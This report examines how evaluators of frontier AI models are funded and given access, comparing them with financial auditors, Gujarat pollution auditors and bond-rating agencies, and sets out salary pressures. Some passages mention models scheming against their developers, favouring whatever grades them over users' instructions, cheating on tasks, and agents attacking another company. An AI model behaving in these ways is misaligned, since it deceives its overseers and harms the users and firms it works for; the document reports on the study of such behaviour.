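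Past collaboration can cause difficulties even if no product is involved. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo and OpenAI have jointly tested training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. An evaluator may find it awkward to report that a method it helped to test doesn't work. However, Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also produced unflattering results. One joint study found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever graded them over users' instructions.

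### Free tokens and computing credits

Developers usually charge for model use by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A short test costs little, but the bill grows quickly when a model works on hard problems for hours and evaluators repeat each attempt to see how much the results vary.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős work, from September 2026, shows how much testing a model can cost. One model's official run could cost at most $20,400, with a limit of $300 on each of 68 problems. All the attempts with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cost more than $220,000 in total, over a third of the $600,000 that Coefficient Giving had granted Epoch for computing two months earlier. These problems tested mathematics rather than safety, but a safety evaluator that lets a model spend hours on a hacking task uses up tokens in the same way.

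METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free model access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research* page. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have done so too. METR describes the free tokens as "significant" but does not give an amount. Companies also gave METR computing credits during its early pilots.

METR uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens used to test a company's own model are an expense of the assessment, like the desk a company lends its financial auditor. Tokens METR uses to write its own software are closer to a donation, because they save it money it would otherwise spend on programmers or model use. Without separate amounts for these uses, outsiders can't tell how much more money METR would have to raise if the free tokens stopped.

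METR could probably cope with losing free model access and computing credits. The $71 million it announced in August 2026 would pay for a lot of model use, even at full price. Because rival developers all supply tokens, METR could also move much of its engineering work from one company's model to another's. A smaller evaluator with one supplier and little money in reserve might have to cancel tests.

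Brundage and colleagues point out that giving evaluators special treatment would undermine a study of how well a developer detects abuse across its whole platform. For example, a criminal might split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. To test whether the company would notice, an evaluator needs accounts that look like any other user's. Such research may break the company's terms of use, so the researchers may need legal protection more than free credits.

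### Access that a company can withdraw

With enough donations, an evaluator can pay the normal price for tokens. But ordinary customers can't buy an unreleased model or its training records, which only the developer can provide. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the outside assessors that OpenAI has let into its offices may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and access to its monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

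A developer that controls access can influence an evaluator without paying it. Brundage and colleagues explain that an evaluator that needs to keep its access may feel implicit pressure to avoid damaging findings or disclosures, or to soften critical conclusions that could bring the company bad press. This can happen without any threat, because the evaluator already knows the company can refuse access next time.

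Having several sources of access protects an evaluator less than having several donors, because one foundation's money can replace another's. If Anthropic stopped cooperating with METR, METR could still study OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could not give it Anthropic's internal records. Evaluators known for having access that others lack may also find it harder to attract donors and staff if they lose it.

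METR's experience suggests that the pressure has limits. It published criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, and a few months later Anthropic gave it deeper access than before. A developer that dropped an evaluator after a harsh report would also look as if it had something to hide, especially after the White House Accord of September 2026. NPR reported that the largest AI companies pledged in the accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

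The pledge is voluntary, and its wording would allow a company to replace a strict evaluator with a gentler one. Journalists would notice if a developer shut out METR, which is unusually well known, but they might not notice if it shut out a small firm with a confidential contract.

In other industries, compulsory audits, standard contracts and regulators give auditors some protection from this pressure. Once the Illinois audit requirement applies, a large frontier developer will have to accept an auditor, but it could still reject one that previously criticised it unless the rules also restrict its choice.

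### Who pays the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. A month later, CNBC reported that nobody had settled how to fund these evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needed "a viable business model".

By late November, the two companies had made different arrangements with different evaluators. The evidence on payment is clearest for Accenture.

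| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Evidence on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | METR takes no pay for risk assessments |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR takes no pay for risk assessments |
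| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Apollo generally asks for market rates |

METR's statement about pay is general and does not mention its embedded work by name. If METR follows the same rule there, donors are paying the salaries of six people who work with Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out operational as well as financial dependence. METR meets this standard in the sense that it could survive without Anthropic, although, like any embedded evaluator, it could not do this assessment without the company's equipment and systems.

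Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its usual policy suggests that it would charge OpenAI for their time, but doesn't confirm that OpenAI is paying in this case. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI has promised Apollo "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", so it is covering at least some of the costs.

OpenAI has also brought in Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect when models deceive, manipulate or try to cheat on their tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

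Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relayed a report from *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is accurate, Goodfire was willing to give up a very large sum to remain a separate company. But its owners could still sell to OpenAI later, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for assessors.

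Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access rather than pay. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

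OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Deeper access would make the assessments more useful, but until OpenAI grants it, the assessors have an extra reason not to upset the company while they write their first reports.

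## How dependence on a client can change an audit's findings

A company's ordinary business decisions before, during and after an audit can bias the result in its favour, even if every sentence in the final report is true. A company that wants a favourable audit therefore seldom has to ask the auditor to write anything false.

### How a client can shape a result

The company usually chooses its auditor. It can interview several candidates, find out which of them were strict with earlier clients, and hire someone else. Auditors know this, so the risk of being passed over can affect them before they have met the company. Bolten and Crockett, who studied 1,800 audits by the eight largest accounting firms from 1971 to 1973, pointed out that auditors competing for business have a reason not to become known as hardliners.

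A narrow scope helps the company because readers tend to remember that a product passed a test and forget what the test covered. According to *Outsider Oversight*, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" across all demographic groups under a method taken from the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if correct, the claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected its pictures of faces. An AI developer could likewise commission a careful study of whether its model helps people build weapons, but never ask anyone to check how well the company protects the model from theft.

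The auditor must also decide how bad a result has to be before it counts as a failure. Suppose a model completes a forbidden hacking task in 3 of 50 attempts. One auditor might report that the model can do the task, and another that the model cannot do it reliably. Both statements are defensible, so a client that prefers the second can argue for it without asking anyone to lie. That argument is easier to win if nobody wrote down a threshold before the test.

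Similar arguments arise over the wording of a draft. "The safeguards failed" can become "the safeguards would benefit from further work", while the numbers in the appendix stay the same. Brundage and colleagues note that people with only public information can rarely tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

A company that controls publication can mislead readers with honest reports. If it commissions five audits and publishes only the two that went well, both may be accurate but together give a false picture, which an auditor without the right to publish cannot correct.

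The hope of repeat work gives the client leverage over all these decisions, even if nobody mentions it. Credit ratings offer some evidence of this. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies that had more reason to press the agency for a high rating or to manipulate the information they gave it.

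Agencies may become more lenient towards old customers, or customers may learn what impresses the agency; these results fit either explanation. An AI developer that uses the same tester for years could also learn what the tests measure, even if the tester remains just as strict. Investors seem to have noticed the problem with ratings, since Mählmann found that they paid less for the bonds of companies that had long relationships with their rating agency.

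### When leniency pays

A simple calculation shows when an auditor that cared only about money would go easy on a client. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the extra chance of losing the client if the auditor writes an honest but unfavourable report.
- *F* is the value of the client's future fees, after the cost of doing the work.
- *q* is the chance that someone later exposes a lenient report.
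- *L* is what the auditor would then lose in other business, lawsuits and fines.

Leniency pays when *p* × *F* is greater than *q* × *L*. The figures in this example are invented for illustration.

| | Small auditor | Large auditor | Small auditor, frequent re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of losing the client (*p*) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Value of its future fees (*F*) | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
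| **Expected cost of honesty** | **$400,000** | **$400,000** | **$400,000** |
| Chance of exposure (*q*) | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Loss if exposed (*L*) | $3 million | $20 million | $3 million |
| **Expected cost of leniency** | **$150,000** | **$1 million** | **$600,000** |
| More profitable choice | Leniency | Honesty | Honesty |

Without re-checks, the small auditor gains $250,000 on average by being lenient. The large auditor has the same incentive with this client but much more business to lose elsewhere. The small auditor would also do better by being honest if the chance of exposure rose above about 13 percent, even if it never won another client.

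The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained the economics behind this comparison in two 1981 papers. One dealt with auditor independence and "low-balling", which means charging a new client less than the first audit costs. Once an auditor knows a client's books, a rival would have to spend money learning them, so the existing auditor can charge more than later audits cost without being undercut. DeAngelo argued that the prospect of losing these later profits along with the client threatens the auditor's independence. The loss on the first audit does not itself threaten it, because the auditor cannot recover that loss whatever it reports.

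The profits that an auditor expects from its clients can also keep it honest. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, treated these profits as a kind of deposit, because an auditor caught cheating for one client could lose its profits from the others. A firm with many clients has a larger deposit and depends less on any single client, so it should be more independent, other things being equal.

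Research cited in *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that companies change auditors more often after receiving a "going concern" report, in which the auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can survive another year. This means *p* in the model is greater than zero, though its size will vary between markets.

DeAngelo's argument is less reassuring about frontier evaluators than about large commercial audit firms. Frontier evaluators have so few possible clients that one that charges fees cannot have hundreds of others whose fees it would risk losing by misreporting for one client. An evaluator that takes no fees has a similar problem if *F* stands for the value of access that a developer could withdraw.

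The model also assumes that an auditor loses business if it is exposed as lenient. But if companies choose their own auditors, some may prefer a lenient one, so exposure could also attract clients. The loss is large only if someone other than the audited companies punishes the auditor, such as a court, a regulator, a donor or an investor who no longer trusts its reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

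The strongest evidence that incentives change auditors' findings comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. In 1996, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

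The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

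The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that they found to be subject to the audit rule. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover a real audit and a modest profit.
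3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what the auditors reported with what a second team found at nearly the same time.

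Under the old system, the auditors' readings differed widely from the repeat readings. For suspended particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the second team found 19 percent there. A reading in that band showed that the plant complied but was less likely to attract attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

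Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely, but they still misreported some readings. Of their particulate readings, 39 percent were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat disappeared when the incentives changed, but some bias may have a psychological cause. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

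The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

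The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of using its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly against plants far above the limits. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to act on it.

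The experiment does not show that central payment alone caused the improvement, because it introduced central payment together with random assignment, re-checks and a higher fee, and later added pay for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes experimentally, and they argue that some would have little effect alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant.

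The evidence on two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and re-checks, is weaker. Average reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, though other changes at the start of the second year could have contributed. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, probably because they realised they might be checked there too. In the leniency model, random assignment and central payment reduce the gain from pleasing a client, while re-checks raise the chance of exposure.

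How far the result applies to AI depends on what the auditor is checking. Auditors in Gujarat used standard instruments to measure against numerical limits, and a second team could repeat a measurement within days. An outside tester can likewise repeat a hacking evaluation on a released model if the model has not changed. Re-checking METR's judgement of confidential evidence inside Anthropic would be much harder, because the second team would need the same access and might reasonably disagree. AI auditors also usually report to a company or the public, neither of which has the power Gujarat's regulator had to cut off a plant's electricity.

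### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Like auditors, rating agencies give investors an outside opinion about a company, in this case how likely it is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970. S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies therefore rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

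*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. At first, only Moody's charged issuers, and it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

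S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that involved a greater conflict of interest, namely those likely to bring in higher fees and those of lower credit quality. In a summary published in 2011, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved about $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The shift was too small to detect from a single rating and became visible only because a second agency had rated the same bonds.

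Higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same switch differently. It reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. The proposed reason is that a contract with the issuer gives an agency more private information, so it may have raised some ratings because it had learned something good.

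This is a serious objection, and it has a parallel in AI, where auditors with a contract often see material that outsiders cannot. The two studies are partly compatible, because better information could make ratings more accurate overall while the wish for fees still pushed some of them upward. But private information does not readily explain why S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain, unless those issuers also had more good news to share.

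More recent comparisons are mixed. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, but Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. With only one investor-paid agency, it is hard to separate the effect of who pays from the quality of the agency.

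Pressure can also differ between teams in one organisation. Griffin and Tang, whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, found that a credit rating agency's surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. An AI audit firm's overall income may therefore be a poorer guide to the pressure on its evaluators than which of them have to win the next contract.

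### Reputation and legal liability

Accounting firms have long argued that they have too much to lose to go easy on an important client. If a well-known company collapses soon after its auditor approved its accounts, the auditor can expect lawsuits and bad publicity. Reynolds and Francis calculated that a lawsuit over a 10 percent fall in the market value of General Motors could be for more than the annual worldwide revenue of any of the "Big Five", then the five largest accounting firms.

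They tested this argument in the firms' local offices, where dependence on a client is easier to see. A Big Five firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the total sales of all the companies the firm audited, but the average client of a local office accounted for about 8 percent of the sales of that office's clients. Losing a large client could force an office to cut staff and reduce its partners' pay, even if the loss barely affected the firm as a whole.

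Reynolds and Francis used 1996 data on 6,747 US companies and 499 audit offices. Of the 2,439 companies that were losing money or had negative cash flow from operations, 224 received a going concern report. An office's larger clients were more likely to receive one than similar smaller clients, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence made auditors lenient. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better.

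The finding is good evidence against the idea that more dependence always produces more leniency. But Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from the logarithm of its sales rather than from the fees it paid, and taking logarithms shrinks the difference between large and small clients. Francis sent the draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, while it was considering whether to ban auditors from consulting for their audit clients. He was the KPMG Distinguished Research Professor at the University of Missouri, and KPMG was one of the firms in the study. That doesn't discredit the result, but readers might want to know it, just as readers of an AI audit might want to know who paid for the audit.

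Two studies from 2002 looked more directly at fees for non-audit services and reached different conclusions. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no significant link between these fees and auditors' willingness to issue going concern reports. They concluded that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the benefits of pleasing the client. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, and made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits.

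The studies may have reached different results partly because they measured different things. Auditors have good reason to be careful about a company close to bankruptcy, because a bankruptcy would soon reveal that they had missed something. In the leniency model, this is a case with a high chance of exposure, whereas small adjustments to a healthy company's profits may never come to light. The absence of leniency in going concern reports is therefore weak evidence about decisions that are harder to check. But neither study was an experiment, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that affect their accounts.

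The collapse of Enron, an energy company, shows how severe the penalty for a bad audit can be and why it may not prevent one. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. That was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain by pleasing Enron. But Andersen's Houston office, which ran the audit, depended on Enron much more. In 2001, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an internal specialist at Andersen who had questioned some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen then took him off Enron matters.

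Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002, a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice for destroying Enron documents, and the firm soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The case does not prove that fees caused Andersen's failures, since auditors can also be careless or deceived. But a firm can act against its own long-term interests when the people handling a client do not share them.

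Reputation and liability probably restrain AI auditors less evenly than they restrain accounting firms. METR is well known, and donors could stop supporting it if it hid a serious problem. A little-known company that sells private reports has less reputation to lose, and a lawsuit can recover no more than its assets and insurance. Mistakes may also take longer to surface. An accounting firm's error is hard to ignore once the company it audited goes bankrupt, but a model may have a dangerous ability for years before anyone uses it, and an accident may not reveal which earlier test should have caught the problem.

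### FrontierMath and pymetrics

Two disputes about paid work in AI involved public complaints about funding. The disputes raised different problems, and neither produced proof that money had changed a result.

Epoch AI released its mathematics test FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged the support on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on the test, up from about 2 percent for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test had not known about OpenAI's role.

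In January 2025, Epoch said that its contract had barred it from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch would withhold some solutions from OpenAI so that it could check results independently.

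Readers in November could not have known that OpenAI had paid for the test on which it would later announce a record, or that it could study most of the answers. Even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to decide which version of a model to release or which methods to improve. Because the disclosure came late, mathematicians could not decide whether to contribute on those terms, and other researchers could not ask about access before the score made headlines.

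When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent, well below OpenAI's figure. The lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and the two tests used different sets of problems. But Epoch published a result that made OpenAI's announcement look less impressive, which counts against the idea that Epoch was protecting OpenAI, its funder.

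By contrast, the Northeastern University academics who audited pymetrics's hiring software disclosed in their paper that pymetrics had paid for the work, so readers could take that into account from the start. It was harder to judge whether the audit had examined enough.

Much of the pymetrics audit concerned whether the company's software correctly applied the "four-fifths rule", a guideline that US regulators use to look for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 50 percent of men, for example, it should pass at least 40 percent of women. The auditors found that pymetrics had implemented its fairness checks as it claimed.

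That finding was useful, because a company could easily advertise such checks without carrying them out. But the audit did not try to establish whether the games pymetrics used to assess applicants could identify people who would do a job well. An employer that chose candidates by lottery would also tend to pass the four-fifths rule. An applicant rejected by a meaningless test has a legitimate complaint even if the test rejects every group at the same rate.

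The audit's limited scope is not evidence that the academics favoured pymetrics on the questions they did examine. To find out whether payment affected those answers, a second team with no money from pymetrics would have to repeat the audit with the same access to the code, much as the engineering colleges repeated the readings in Gujarat.

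## Competing with AI developers for technical staff

Repeating an audit requires a second qualified team, and AI auditors already have trouble staffing the first. The companies they would be auditing can often make more generous offers to the people they need most. Pay therefore affects how much money an auditor has to raise and which funders can afford to provide it.

### Why auditors and developers want the same people

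METR says a developer's case that its model is safe increasingly depends on fine details of how it trained the model and built the safeguards. Someone who has never worked on such training may miss a weak step in the argument. METR therefore tries to hire people who might otherwise join a frontier developer, so it competes for staff with the companies it assesses.

METR wrote that its research was limited mainly by the growth of its team, and that fundraising constrained its recruiting "to some degree", especially as AI companies raised their pay. This account comes from Barnes's appeal for donations, where she had a reason to stress money. METR still had difficulty hiring after it raised $71 million, so money was probably only part of the problem.

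Some of METR's newer work needs a rare mix of skills. In its August 2026 advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR sought people to spend up to several weeks at a time inside a developer, investigating incidents that can involve tens of thousands of actions by AI agents. Applicants had to have handled severe security breaches from start to finish and to understand how developers train and monitor frontier models well enough to work out why an agent had misbehaved. Developers would also want to hire people with these skills after their own agents had attacked another company.

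In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, was already reporting complaints that too few people could evaluate AI systems. Anthropic told the agency that the people who knew how to attack a model's safeguards worked at private AI companies.

A lack of staff can also limit the number of audits. When METR explained why its early pilots should not be considered audits, it said its future role would depend partly on whether it could hire enough people without neglecting its research on evaluation methods.

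Auditors of ordinary commercial AI compete less directly with frontier developers for staff. A firm that checks hiring software for bias needs statisticians and people who know employment law, few of whom would otherwise be training frontier models. It competes for them with banks, consultancies and software companies, which pay well but seldom offer shares in a frontier developer.

### Advertised pay at METR, Apollo and the UK institute

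METR advertises high salaries for a nonprofit. In the first half of 2026, METR (2026) offered new technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, and said it would consider paying much more to exceptional researchers. Apollo Research, which became a for-profit company in 2026, advertised lower salaries on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site. It can also offer shares, as it did in its job advertisement *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*.

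The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays the least of the three. Its figures below come from two job advertisements, *Research Engineer* (April 2026) and *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* (October 2025). The dollar equivalents use the exchange rate in Apollo's advertisement, about $1.35 to the pound.

| Employer and job | Date | Location | Yearly salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | Early 2026 | Berkeley | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
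| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | Early 2026 | Berkeley | $285,548–$428,581 | None |
| METR, cyberforensics | August 2026 | Berkeley | $402,048–$578,583 | None |
| Apollo, control researcher | September 2026 | San Francisco | $204,000–$385,000 | Not specified |
| Apollo, control researcher | September 2026 | London | £136,000–£258,000 (about $184,000–$348,000) | Not specified |
| Apollo, evaluations | February 2026 | London | £100,000–£200,000 (about $135,000–$270,000) | Offered |
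| AISI, research engineer, level 4 | April 2026 | London | £85,000–£95,000 (about $115,000–$128,000) | None |
| AISI, research scientist, level 7 | October 2025 | London | £145,000 (about $196,000) | None |

Location explains only part of these differences. Apollo pays about 11 percent more in San Francisco than in London for the same job, but AISI's highest package is about $90,000 below METR's lowest salary for technical staff. The jobs also require different levels of experience. METR requires at least eight years for its infrastructure engineer, while Apollo does not require its evaluators to have a formal background or industry experience.

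AISI has had to work around the civil service pay scale to offer even this much. It advertises technical pay as a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which at the top level is £76,230 on a base of £68,770. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into a pension. At the top level, this is worth about £20,000 a year.

METR's salaries have risen quickly. In 2024, it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In December 2025, it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a more senior job, advertised in *Research Stream Lead*. A few months later, it merged its research vacancies into the single technical post in the table. The minimum salary for that post is 59 percent higher than the 2024 minimum for research engineers, although the work is not identical.

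How these salaries compare with pay at a frontier developer depends on whether the comparison includes shares. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". METR doesn't say which companies or jobs it means, and it is trying to attract applicants, so the claim needs some caution. An older METR posting compared its pay with that of technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity".

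That exclusion matters a great deal because a developer can add shares to a salary, while a nonprofit has none to give. If METR's description of its base salaries is right, a recruit who chooses METR over a developer may lose little in salary but would give up the value of the developer's shares. Nobody knows that value in advance, because a private company's shares can multiply in value, or its employees may be unable to sell them for years.

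### What one job offer can do to a small budget

AVERI's launch budget shows how quickly pay at this level uses up a small organisation's money. Kahn reported that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. That has to cover offices, lawyers, computing, travel, payroll taxes and health insurance as well as salaries. AVERI is a think tank and probably needs fewer engineers than a testing group does, so the figures that follow are for a hypothetical auditor with the same budget and are not estimates of what AVERI pays.

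If such an auditor spent half its budget on pay, roughly as METR did in 2024, its 14 staff would earn an average of about $232,000, well below the bottom of METR's current range for technical staff. Paying all 14 the midpoint of that range, about $394,000, would take 85 percent of the budget and leave less than $1 million a year for everything else.

If salaries instead take 70 percent of the budget, the average salary would be $325,000. A developer might then offer one of the researchers a salary of $500,000 and another $500,000 a year in shares. These offer figures are invented to illustrate why shares make the competition so expensive.

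| The auditor's response | Extra cost per year | Extra cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Match the salary for one researcher | $175,000 | $350,000 |
| Match the salary and shares for one researcher | $675,000 | $1.35 million |
| Match the salary and shares for five researchers | $3.375 million | $6.75 million |

The auditor could find $175,000 by delaying a hire. Matching the whole offer would cost more than two average salaries, and a nonprofit would have to pay it all in cash. The researcher might accept less, because cash is worth more than the same amount in shares that may be hard to sell. But keeping five researchers on these terms would raise the two-year budget from $13 million to $19.75 million. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched.

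Matching one offer, at an extra $675,000 a year, would take 1,350 gifts of $500, though one client or one large foundation could provide the money. FAR.AI limits its income from for-profit developers to a tenth of its revenue. Under the same limit, an auditor with $6.5 million a year could earn at most $650,000 from developers, slightly less than it would need to match that offer. An auditor that relied on fees to meet rising wages would soon have to loosen the limit or find much more money elsewhere.

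An auditor can't easily reverse a pay rise it gave to keep someone, so raising pay to retain staff makes the loss of a big donor or client more damaging.

METR listed 27 technical staff on its website in November 2026, not counting its leadership. If their salaries averaged the midpoint of METR's advertised range, their base pay alone would total about $10.6 million a year, more than METR's entire spending in 2024, which was about $8 million. This is a rough estimate, since actual salaries may be higher or lower, but it helps explain why METR needed to raise so much money in 2026.

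### Shares and hopes of a later job

People who leave a developer often keep shares in it. If a tester owns $2 million of shares in a former employer, a damaging report that lowers their value by 2 percent would cost the tester $40,000, about six weeks' pay at $325,000 a year. A single report may not affect the share price, but an outsider who learned of the shares would reasonably wonder whether they had influenced the tester's findings.

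Auditors who hold equity in an AI developer could sell it to remove the conflict of interest, but private companies often restrict when employees and former employees can sell. Barnes had to wait to sell her OpenAI equity for this reason. Kahn noted in January that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to list on the stock market within a year or two. A listing would eventually make their shares much easier to sell. It would also put those shares into the index funds in many people's pensions, so more auditors would own a tiny part of the companies they examine.

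Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit and disclose any indirect interests, such as investments in a fund that holds its shares. Other team members could own shares if they disclose them. The proposal is a compromise, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier developers, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors.

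The weakness of this compromise is that the lead auditor may not do the most important tests. A junior member who owns shares could decide that an odd result isn't worth reporting to the lead auditor. Apollo Research's stricter bar on financial interests covers the whole team, which is probably easier to manage when few of its staff come from the developer being audited.

The proposed ban on direct holdings also applies only to shares in the company under audit. A lead auditor who owned shares in Anthropic could therefore run an audit of OpenAI, even though a harsh report might help Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which would at least let readers see such a holding.

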